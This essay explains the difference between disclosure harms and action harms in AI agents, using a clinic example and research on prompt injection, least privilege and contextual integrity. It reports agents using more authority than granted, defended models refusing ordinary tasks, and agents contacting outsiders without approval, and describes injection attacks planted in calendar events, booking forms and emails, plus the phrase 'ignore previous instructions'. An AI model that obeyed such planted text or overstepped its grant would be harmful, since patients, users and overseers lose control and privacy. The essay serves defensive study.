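# Information-disclosure harms and action harms in agentic AI systems

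## What changes when an AI system acts instead of only answering?

Disclosure harm is damage an AI system causes when sensitive information reaches a person or system that should not have it, as when a bank's chatbot gives one customer another customer's balance. Action harm is damage the system causes by changing something outside itself, for example by deleting a file, paying an invoice, sending a message or deploying software (putting a new version into live use). A system that only answers questions can leak information, but someone else has to act on its answers before anything in the world changes. A system that can act may do both kinds of damage, sometimes in a single step, such as emailing a patient's record to the wrong address.

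In writing on AI, phrases such as "information harm" can also refer to the danger that a model gives out harmful know-how, like instructions for making a weapon. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), for instance, uses "information hazards" for harmful or inaccurate content that a model generates. Disclosure harm excludes these cases because it depends on who has read the information, as when a blood test is leaked.

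### Models, tools and agents

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of writing, to continue a text. It can answer a question, but on its own it can do nothing beyond producing text. An agent is an AI system built on a language model that can also take several steps towards a goal and call tools, which are ordinary software functions that do things like search a database, send an email or run code. In one of Stein's examples, a language model can recommend shares, while an agent with the right tool can also carry out the trade.

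The model uses tools by writing tool calls, which are structured text requests containing a tool's name and its arguments. To cancel an appointment, the model might write "cancel_appointment" followed by a patient number and a date. Software around the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model then writes either another request or its final answer. For the model, cancelling an appointment and describing how to cancel one are much the same activity, since both consist of producing text. The difference is in what the software does with that text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) likewise note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

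Read tools are meant only to retrieve information, while write tools change the state of a system. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the main open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. If a developer leaves a tool unmarked, the standard assumes that it may change or destroy things. But the marks are only hints from the developer, and the project warns that a dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only and still have it delete the user's files. The project also points out that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what else the agent can do.

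Either kind of harm can come from a plain mistake or from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. The attack works because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell who wrote which. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which the attacker, without needing to break into anything, put instructions in the description of a calendar event. The agent read the calendar through one tool, and a second tool, which could run code on the user's machine, gave it a way to carry out the instructions.

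### An older division, and what it misses

Computer security had a version of this distinction long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes three categories of violation, which Saltzer and Schroeder credited to security specialists such as Anderson. Unauthorised release is when someone without permission reads stored information and takes advantage of it. Unauthorised modification is when someone changes stored information without permission, even if they can't see what they are changing. Unauthorised denial of use is when someone stops a legitimate user from reading or changing information, for example by crashing the system or firing a bullet into the computer.

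Security engineers now call the matching goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. The 1975 text hints at a coarser split, because it describes both modification and denial as sabotage but does not use that word for release. Its opening example also separates the power to change records from the power to disclose them. An airline's reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but the airline might want to prevent him from printing the full passenger list, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The clerk could therefore harm a passenger by cancelling a booking, even though he could not disclose the full list.

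The actions agents take do not always fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sorts thirteen harmful behaviours of malicious agent tools by these three goals. It puts deleting files under integrity, and encrypting them so that the owner cannot open them under availability. The effect on the owner is much the same, so deletion could also be filed under availability. Deploying a faulty new version of a program alters a running system, which is a failure of integrity. It also harms availability if the program crashes and customers lose access, and confidentiality if the program shows customers each other's accounts. Sending a message is a confidentiality problem when the contents are secret, but a message that is merely false is hard to classify. For example, a message that wrongly tells a patient to stay at home alters no stored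 record and locks nobody out.

Payments fit the three goals even less well. Suppose an agent pays an invoice twice. All three goals are intact, since nobody has read anything in secret, the bank's ledger shows both payments correctly, and the account holder can log in whenever she likes, but she has still lost the money. Although the double payment arguably matches Saltzer and Schroeder's wording for modification, because the balance is stored information that the agent changed against the owner's wishes, the remedy for corrupted information is to restore the right figure, and here the figure is already right. The taxonomy from Hu and colleagues has trouble with such harms too. It puts the misuse of a stolen password, with the unexpected charges it can bring, under confidentiality, next to the theft of the password, although the victim will complain about the bill. Contracts raise the same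 difficulty, since an agent that accepts a supplier's offer may leave every file in order and its owner with an obligation she never wanted.

These gaps follow from the purpose of the 1975 scheme. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about information stored in shared computers, and they expressly excluded features that only prevent mistakes from their definition of protection. Those limits were sensible for their subject, but an agent falls outside them because its effects can reach well beyond the computer and because a program with every permission it needs can still do the wrong thing by mistake. The paper's definition of "unauthorised" fits agents better, since it covers anything that happens contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, even if the system's own rules allowed it. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

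Later writers have amended the scheme by adding goals. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang keep the original three and add safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and what they call agency control, which means that the model cannot exceed the user's intent, its tool privileges or the organisation's policy when it acts in the world. Agency control covers the double payment, but the longer list is less useful for sorting because their survey links tool misuse to every goal except fairness.

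The split between disclosure and action is cruder than the division into confidentiality, integrity and availability, but easier to apply. Disclosure harm is close to a failure of confidentiality. Action harm covers failures of integrity and availability caused by an agent's own acts, along with payments, contracts and false messages that don't fit well into those three categories. Some failures are neither disclosure harms nor action harms. For example, if outsiders flood a chatbot with requests until it stops responding, that is a failure of availability, but the chatbot has not acted on anything.

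### One request at a clinic

An imaginary clinic has an assistant with four tools, for searching patient records, answering staff, messaging patients and cancelling appointments. The search tool is a read tool. The answering tool puts text on a staff member's screen and changes nothing in the clinic's systems. The messaging and cancelling tools are write tools. The clinic could install an answer-only version with just the search and answering tools, or an acting version with all four.

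A receptionist tells an AI assistant that Dr Lind will be ill on Thursday and asks it to sort out the doctor's afternoon patients. An assistant that only answers searches the records and replies with six patients' names, appointment times and telephone numbers, plus a draft message. The receptionist reads the list, cancels the appointments and contacts the patients herself. An assistant that can act runs the same search, then cancels the six appointments, messages the patients and reports that the job is done.

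| Step | What can go wrong | Answer-only version | Acting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the records | The search returns full medical notes where names and times would do | More material that the answer could leak | More material that the answer or the messages could leak |
| Read what comes back | A patient has planted instructions in a booking form | A distorted answer | A distorted answer, and unwanted cancellations or messages |
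| Cancel appointments | The assistant picks the wrong patients | Nothing, unless the receptionist follows the wrong list | Action harm |
| Message patients | A message goes to the wrong person and names the reason for the visit | Nothing, unless the receptionist sends the draft | Disclosure harm and action harm together |
| Answer the receptionist | The reply shows a diagnosis she has no business seeing | Disclosure harm | Disclosure harm |

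The cancellation step shows the change most clearly. Suppose the clinic has two doctors called Lind and the assistant picks the wrong one. If the assistant only answers, the receptionist gets the wrong list, but she knows both doctors and has a fair chance of noticing. If she misses the error, she cancels six patients' appointments herself. That harm comes from bad information. It is neither a disclosure harm, since no secret got out, nor an action harm, since the assistant changed nothing. If the assistant can act, the six patients lose their appointments before anyone has looked at a list, and other patients may have taken the slots by the time someone does. This harm also involves no disclosure of private information.

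The last row is the same for both versions, and a clinic that worries only about the new powers will overlook it. Whether the receptionist should see a diagnosis depends on who is sharing what information with whom and on what terms, an idea from a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. The clinic would still have to answer that question if it removed the write tools.

The planted instruction has different effects in the two versions. Suppose one of the six, booking online, typed into the "reason for visit" box an order to send him the whole afternoon's list. The answer-only assistant may well be fooled, but the worst result is a strange reply on the receptionist's screen, which the attacker cannot see. The acting assistant has a tool for messaging patients, so it could send him the list. Limiting the tool to telephone numbers already on file would not help, because his is one of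 them. A write tool therefore adds the risk of action harm and also gives an attacker a way to receive leaked information.

Conversely, an assistant that could cancel appointments by reference number but could not open a record would be much like the airline's reservation clerk. It could do a good deal of damage but would have almost no information to reveal.

### Agents now on sale

Consumer products are rarely that narrow. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that keep working after the user has closed the conversation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported at the launch in September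 that each Dot runs on its own cloud machine with its own browser, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps.

One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* involves both disclosure and action risks. The agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The agent has to know what the user bought to notice the price drop. It probably also has to read a page written by someone else to check the policy, and that page could contain planted text. The refund request changes something at the shop and very likely sends the shop some of the user's details.

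OpenAI asks for approval when an agent is about to act. It does much the same for its workplace agents. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that can write need a person's approval by default, while the permissions of the connected systems largely determine what an agent may read. OpenAI gives developers stricter advice in *Safety in building agents*, which recommends that users confirm every operation, including reads.

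Dots are typical in having both sorts of tool. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them into perception tools (which read), reasoning tools (which analyse) and action tools (which write). About half were perception tools and 36 per cent were action tools, but action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over those sixteen months. Downloads are a rough measure of use because they count installations, not tool calls. Nine in ten downloads were of packages for software work, so the figures describe programmers' agents better than a clinic's. Still, 11,174 of the 19,388 packages in the study (58 per cent) contained at least one action tool, and, according to Model Context Protocol, users routinely combine several packages in one session. An agent put together that way can usually read something private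 and change something too.

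## Does the harm lie in the output or in the authority behind it?

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), Li and Zhao argue that a chatbot causes harm through the text it produces, while an agent causes harm by using authority that nobody gave it. They conclude that developers cannot train safe action into a model and must instead check its actions from outside. Safety training has largely taught models to refuse bad requests, so if Li and Zhao are right, much of it addresses the wrong problem once the model becomes an agent.

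Their term "content harm" covers toxic text, defamation, instructions for wrongdoing and leaked secrets. Only the last of these is disclosure harm, and its place on the list is doubtful.

### Three conditions for a safe action

For Li and Zhao, content harm depends only on the text a model emits, because a piece of disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. A model can in principle learn to identify such harm from texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it can prevent the harm by not producing the text.

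Action harm needs two more quantities. Exercised authority, auth(*a*), is the power the action uses, and granted authority, *A*, is what the user has permitted. An action is over-privileged when some part of auth(*a*) lies outside *A*. It also matters where the instruction came from, since the tool call "delete_user(7731)" looks the same whether an administrator ordered it or an attacker planted it in a web page. Li and Zhao therefore set three conditions, each equal to 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

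- Competence: C(*a*) = 1 if the action accomplishes what the user wants.
- Restraint: R(*a*) = 1 if auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, meaning that the action uses no authority beyond the grant.
- Resistance: B(*a*) = 1 if the action does not obey an attacker, whether the attacker asks directly or through prompt injection.

A response *a* passes only if it meets all three conditions, S\*(*a*) = C(*a*) ∧ R(*a*) ∧ B(*a*), so refusing a legitimate request fails because it leaves the job undone.

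Whether an act counts as over-privileged depends largely on how precisely *A* is described. In the case of the clinic assistant that cancels the wrong Dr Lind's appointments, if the grant is "may cancel appointments", the assistant stayed within it and the harm is a failure of competence. The same act is over-privileged if the grant is "may cancel this Dr Lind's appointments on Thursday afternoon". Li and Zhao list specifying *A* as their first open problem, but their definition of action harm already relies on a solution.

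### Why a refusal score misses over-privilege

Li and Zhao say that the field usually scores an agent 1 if it refuses a malicious request or complies with a benign one, and 0 otherwise.

Now suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to cancel six appointments. In one run, it uses a tool that can edit only Dr Lind's calendar. In another, it uses an administrator's tool that can edit every calendar in the clinic, although the receptionist's grant covers only Dr Lind's. The request was benign and the assistant complied in both runs, so ref(*a*) = 0 and each run scores 1. But R(*a*) is 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Any score calculated only from ref(*a*) and *y* must be the same for both runs, because those inputs are the same, so no such score can detect over-privilege.

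The proof is sound but close to a truism, since a score can't reflect something left out of its inputs. It also concerns a way of scoring agents and leaves open what a model can learn. Evaluators can fix the score by adding the missing input. For example, *Ajar* (2026) introduces a measure that starts from the calls a task needs and calculates the share of unneeded calls a defence lets through, giving more weight to the more harmful calls.

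The blind spot matters in practice. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to refuse harmful requests. One model's refusal rate on a standard test rose from 0 to 79.5 per cent, and the other's from 21.6 to 85.8 per cent, so both looked far safer by that measure. But on a separate test of whether agents use a more powerful tool than they need, the first model's rate of over-privilege fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent, and the second's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

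### The deleted account

Li and Zhao open their paper with an agent that has a tool for deleting user accounts. Someone asks it to demonstrate the deletion feature by removing user 7731 "as part of QA testing". The ordinary model refuses. A version with extra training against prompt injection deletes the account, and Li and Zhao report that it does so in 78 per cent of such attacks. They attribute this to the request lacking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which the training had taught the model to associate with danger.

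The 78 per cent figure comes from an earlier paper, Li and Zhao's *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), which compared small open models of seven or eight billion parameters with versions trained to resist injection. One test used 350 hand-picked prompts, 289 of them attacks and 61 harmless technical texts. The figure is for one model, Llama-3-8B, with one defence, StruQ, on attacks with a plausible cover story. Without the defence, the model obeyed 22 per cent of these attacks.

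That gap partly results from how Li and Zhao chose the attacks. They included 160 of the 289 because undefended models had refused them and defended models had carried them out. They say the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not to estimate how often they occur. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the same defence raised the share of attacks refused from 12.8 to 18.0 per cent. The 78 per cent figure is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but it does not show how often other agents would delete the account.

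The ordinary model's refusal is also hard for the theory to explain. The model replied that it had no proof that it was in a test environment or that the user had permission to delete accounts. It had no more information about the grant than the defended model, but it handled the request correctly. A model without access to *A* can still treat the missing information as a reason to stop or ask.

Other work better supports the broader claim that defence training can make an agent less safe. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an email assistant 4,200 pairs of business emails that invited a reply. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to any of them. An undefended model with 70 billion parameters replied to about half the emails, and a version trained to resist injection replied to more than 85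 per cent.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) offers a likely reason for such failures. Training examples are labeled only "benign" or "malicious". These labels do not encode anyone's intent, so the model can score well by learning the typical wording and position of an attack.

Defence training can also make models worse at ordinary tasks. Li and Zhao gave their small models 97 harmless tasks with several steps. The undefended models failed at the first step on about 3 per cent of them, and the versions with the two older defences on 47 to 77 per cent. One defended model refused to look for a report in a folder, saying it could not access files, although it had a tool for that. But a model with Meta SecAlign, a newer defence, completed 85.6 per cent of the tasks, against 86.6 per cent for undefended Llama-3-8B. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which introduced the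 method, also reported no noticeable loss of usefulness. The loss therefore looks like a fault of particular methods, which weakens the case that it follows from the nature of action harm.

### How often do agents keep to the least privilege?

Li and Zhao also cite a finding that agents meet least privilege from start to finish on fewer than 15 per cent of ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. The figure comes from *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers email, online shopping and file management. Shawn Li and Yue Zhao also co-wrote that paper.

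Skills are written guides that tell an agent how to do a kind of job and what it may do along the way. In the benchmark's first test, with 600 requests, ten leading models of the time each had to pick from 20 skills the least powerful one that would do the job. In the second, with 1,543 requests, each model received the full guide for the right skill and a list of 56 to 62 tools, and had to pick the smallest and least powerful set of tools that would do the job. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, made exactly the right choice in 54.8 per cent of cases in the first test and 26.1 per cent in the second. Multiplying the two rates gives 14.3 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the worst model.

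No agent in the study carried a request from start to finish. Li and colleagues call their estimate an optimistic upper bound, but that is true only if success in one test is unrelated to success in the other. If the same requests tend to be easy at both stages, the true rate could be higher, up to 26 per cent for the best model.

More importantly, a choice that was too narrow also counted as a miss. By subtraction, about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7's answers in the second test were too narrow. These may have left the task unfinished, but they did not exceed any authority. Including every answer that avoided excess privilege in the same multiplication raises the model's result from 14 to about 34 per cent. That is still poor, but it is a different finding, and the too-narrow answers undercut Li and Zhao's statement that errors always run towards more power.

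The wording of requests also strongly affected the results. Models failed the first test 3 to 17 per cent of the time when the request made the necessary scope nearly explicit, but 75 to 87 per cent of the time when it hinted at a broader scope than the job needed. Tool design also encourages overly broad calls, since the most powerful call is often the easiest to write. A narrow tool may require the name of a folder or an account, while a broad tool needs few details or none.

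Working independently of Li and Zhao, Yang and colleagues found much lower rates of over-privilege for some of the same models. They built 544 scenarios with six tools each, any of which could do the job, and made the three weaker tools return temporary errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones in fewer than 10 per cent of scenarios, compared with failure rates of 40 and 57 per cent in the two FORTIS tests. Much of the gap is probably because Yang and colleagues threw out scenarios whose wording made the powerful tools look preferable, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately made the powerful tools more convenient. Over-privilege is clearly common in some models and settings, but its rate varies too much for a single percentage to describe agents in general.

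Both benchmarks also measure something slightly different from Li and Zhao's restraint condition. They compare the agent's choice with what the task needs, and an agent can use more power than the task needs without exceeding its permissions. In Yang and colleagues' test, the agent had permission to use all six tools.

### A leaked secret depends on who hears it

Leaked secrets are a more serious problem for Li and Zhao's division, because the harm depends on who receives them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built the theory of contextual integrity on this point. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as medicine or friendship. She does not equate privacy with secrecy, since patients have to tell doctors embarrassing things and that flow is proper.

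*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as the subject's consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) notes that changing any one of the five produces a new flow, which may violate a norm that the original flow did not.

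Suppose the clinic's assistant writes, "Maria Holt's biopsy result is back and Dr Lind wants to see her." The assistant is the sender, Holt is the subject and the information is medical. Only the recipient and the condition change in this table, which follows the norms you would expect at most clinics.

| Recipient | Condition | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Holt | She is the patient | Yes |
| Dr Lind | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
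| The receptionist | To book a visit | Doubtful, since a name and a time would do |
| Holt's sister | With Holt's consent | Yes |
| Holt's sister | Without Holt's consent | No |
| Another patient | None | No |

The sentence is identical in every row, so any function of the text alone must give all six rows the same value. This argument applies Li and Zhao's proof to disclosure. A score based on the text cannot distinguish Holt from the stranger, just as a refusal score cannot distinguish the two calendar tools. An email's address line helps a little, but it does not show whether Holt has agreed to let her sister know.

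Li and Zhao's description of content harm fits instructions for making a weapon fairly well, but it does not fit leaked secrets. They leave open exactly where the boundary between content and action lies.

### The two harms side by side

Disclosure harm therefore depends on the recipient and the terms of sharing, while action harm depends on the authority granted. *Context Reasoner* (2025) expresses contextual integrity as a formula that can be compared with the restraint condition. A flow of information of type *i* about subject *s*, from sender *d* to recipient *r*, is proper if the setting has some transmission principle *p* for which *p*(*s*, *d*, *r*, *i*) is true.

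| | Disclosure harm | Action harm |
|---|---|---|
| Condition to meet | *p*(*s*, *d*, *r*, *i*) is true for some accepted *p* | auth(*a*) ⊆ *A* |
| What the text usually shows | The information, often the subject, sometimes an address | The tool's name and arguments |
| What the text usually lacks | The recipient's role, consent, purpose | The grant, and the true source of the instruction |
| Who sets the standard | Social norms, the law, often the subject | The user or the organisation |

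Purpose has an uncertain place in the theory. A receptionist may need to know about a patient's biopsy to book the right room, but should not gossip about it. Nissenbaum's five parameters do not include a separate one for how the recipient uses the information, although in 2019 she was increasingly persuaded that "use" should be a sixth.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat the two harms as even more alike by applying the five parameters to actions. The sender becomes whoever originated the request, the recipient is whoever or whatever receives the result, and the subject is anyone whose data or interests are at stake. The information type becomes the kind of action, and the transmission principle becomes the user's delegation. On this account, cancelling an appointment without permission has the same structure as revealing a diagnosis without consent.

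The two kinds of harm still differ in the last row of the table. The receptionist can authorise the assistant to send messages, but she cannot waive Holt's confidentiality. Suppose that, without Holt's consent, she asks it to text the biopsy result to Holt's sister, whose number is on file. The assistant does what the user wants, uses a tool she is allowed to use and follows no outside attacker's instructions. It appears to meet all three of Li and Zhao's conditions, yet Holt has still suffered a disclosure harm. Li and Zhao could reply that *A* should exclude improper disclosures, but then *A* would have to include the norms of medical privacy as well as the receptionist's permissions.

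An agent's authority also includes what it can read. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent needs to check a calendar and picks a tool that can also open the user's emails and files. The agent is over-privileged even if it changes nothing, and private material could end up in its next answer. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 of them (nearly 10 per cent). The most common pattern combined data access with actions, both beyond what the user had intended.

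### Can a deployer put the grant in the prompt?

Li and Zhao's case against training depends on the claim that what the model reads doesn't include the authority it has been granted. The tool call the model writes certainly doesn't include it, but the model's input can, because whoever deploys the agent can state the limits in the prompt.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how much an explicit limit helps. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked an assistant to do an internal job it was allowed to do and to send an outsider a message its principal had not approved. With no explicit limit, GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the principal stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

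The second FORTIS test is less encouraging, because the models failed on 45 to 67 per cent of requests even though each had a guide that spelled out what the skill allowed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model had the information it needed to comply, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Zhao's later explanation that the information was missing. The two experiments may differ in difficulty. "Ask before writing to outsiders" is a single rule about an easily recognised act, while a guide of several hundred words and a set of about sixty overlapping tools leave much more room for error.

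Training can also improve restraint. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing a task with weaker tools and penalised them for turning to a stronger one too soon. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privilege on new scenarios from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, with almost no change in its general abilities. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which software hidden from the model calculates the authority behind each action and penalises only the excess. Neither method depends on labelling requests as benign or malicious, because the reward itself accounts for authority.

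Training can therefore teach a model restraint, but it cannot supply facts that the model has no way to learn, and it does not guarantee restraint, as the remaining 27 per cent shows. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reaches a similar position on labels that show agents how powerful each tool is. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools, and worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege, but the paper treats them as a complement to outside enforcement.

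Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a proof about missing facts. Suppose a patient writes in a booking form that Dr Lind has approved an extra appointment, and the assistant cannot check. The assistant reads the same words whether the claim is true or false, so it must book the appointment with the same probability, *p*, in either case. If the claim is true, the assistant wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p*, and if the claim is false, it wrongly books with probability *p*. The two error rates add to 1, so lowering one raises the other. The proof does not show how often such cases arise, which depends on what the agent can verify.

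A check outside the model has the same limit. Li and Zhao want a separate program to compare each proposed action with the grant, then allow it, narrow it or pass it to a human. The program can catch the false claim only if it has a record of what Dr Lind approved, and a model with access to that record could look it up too. The program does have the advantage of applying the rule mechanically, whereas a model may read the rule and still pick the convenient tool.

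Outside checks are possible for disclosure as well. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a system that enforces contextual integrity through the architecture of document retrieval, without relying on the model's judgement. Writing the rules is harder. A clinic could spend an afternoon listing the calendars its assistant may edit, but *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy, and concludes that fixed filters are not enough. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) adds that software versions of Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity tend to rely on fixed norms taken from statutes, surveys or their authors' own judgement, and that none of these sources reliably captures what people in a given setting owe one another.

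## What must a system be able to do before each harm can happen?

Any clinic can decide which tools its assistant gets, even though few could write down every rule about who may hear what. To choose tools that limit harm, the clinic has to know which abilities each harm requires. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has three abilities. An attacker may need only two to cause damage, and an agent can cause damage by mistake with just one.

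### What a thief needs

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed the three abilities that together make theft possible. Simon Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", and his trifecta consists of:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have influenced
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker

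The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the private data gives the attacker something to steal, and the external communication delivers it. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public problem reports that anyone can write, open private code, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them.

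According to Willison, companies that learn of such a flaw usually fix it by blocking the route by which data leaves. He advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta, because he doesn't trust filters that promise to catch planted instructions. In web security, a filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks is inadequate, since a determined attacker will look for the other 5 per cent. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison summarises in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), provides good evidence for his pessimism. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences and kept revising their attempts. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

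An agent can leak information without being able to send it outside the organisation. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated banks, law firms and consultancies where the attacker was a colleague. In some attacks, the agent only had to copy protected information into a shared folder or calendar that the colleague could open.

The trifecta describes theft. A leak by mistake, such as the diagnosis on the receptionist's screen, needs only private data and the wrong reader.

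### What damage needs

Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection can do nastier things. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or unlock a front door only needs the agent to read something the attacker wrote and have the power to change something. The agent doesn't need to know any secrets or send any messages. For example, if an attacker planted an order in the clinic's booking form to cancel all of Thursday's appointments and the agent obeyed, patients would lose their appointments even though the attacker learned nothing about them.

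A system only has to be able to change something to cause harm by an honest mistake, as when the assistant cancels the wrong Dr Lind's appointments. This table lists the minimum a system must be able to do for each event to happen.

| Event | Untrusted input | Private data | A way to reach the wrong person | Power to change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft by prompt injection | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
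| Leak by mistake | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Damage by prompt injection | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Damage by mistake | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

A precaution against one harm may therefore give no protection against the other. Cutting off private data prevents theft and accidental leaks, but the agent can still delete things. Keeping out untrusted input prevents attackers from using the agent to steal data or take harmful actions, but the agent can still leak data or delete things by mistake.

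Removing an agent's power to change things would prevent all damage, but the task often requires that power. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on part of AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. When the operating system blocked every function that the user's task did not need, attacks succeeded in 7 per cent of cases, down from 48 per cent. All the attacks that still worked used functions the task did need. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill. The 7 per cent is a best case, because Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from the benchmark's solutions. Someone who has to grant functions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

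### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) proposes one rule to cover both theft and damage. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. Under that guideline, programmers should pick no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*).

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

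- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. At a minimum, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should have another reliable way to check them. Meta gives three hypothetical agents as examples.

| Agent | Properties it keeps | What the developer restricts |
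|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in isolation without the user's logged-in accounts, and the agent gets little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits only material from trusted authors |

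An agent's properties can also change partway through a session. The agent might search the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

Property C covers both the ability to send stolen data out and the ability to do damage. Willison welcomed this combination because it filled the gap in his trifecta. On reflection, he objected to Meta's diagram labelling every pair of properties "safe". He wrote that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data, but added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

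Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those inside a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label in the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply makes the rule work by defining B very broadly. If B includes every system that matters, then a tool that can change such a system gives the agent both B and C, and any untrusted input breaks the rule. For damage, the Rule of Two then reduces to the two conditions in the table above. An agent that reads untrusted input should not be able to change anything important unless someone is supervising it. The developer still has to decide which systems are important.

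Ayzenberg's test of what matters also covers only effects on the agent's user. Meta's research assistant is allowed to fill in forms on any website. Planted text could get it to fill the clinic's online calendar with bookings for invented patients, using no private data and none of the user's accounts. The user would lose nothing, but real patients could not get an appointment. Willison's objection holds for cases like this one.

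Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the dangers the rule does not address, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The internal coding agent satisfies the rule because it reads only trusted material, but it can change live systems, so it could still delete by mistake a production database that nobody had asked it to touch.

Teams of agents raise another difficulty because the properties can be spread among them. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a firm's suppliers. One agent could only read suppliers' emails, while the others could see the firm's records or bank information and act on them. Each agent followed the Rule of Two, but the team broke it because the agents passed text to one another. Alhindi then sent an email with a planted request to change a supplier's bank details. In 23 of 40 runs, the request reached the agent that managed the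 bank's list of payees, and in 7 of those, that agent changed the supplier's account. No payments went to the wrong account because the invoices had already been approved with the old one, but later payments would have gone to the new account.

When Alhindi replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracted four fields from each invoice, no account changed in 40 runs. The experiment used one small model and one malicious email, so other teams could do better or worse. The team's permissions showed the path from the inbox to the bank before any agent had run.

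### Is a read-only agent safe?

A read-only agent is fairly unlikely to cause action harm, as long as its tools only read. A tool can be labeled read-only by honest mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes an AI-assisted review of agent tools that rated a browser search tool as needing no undo and missed an option for naming an output file.

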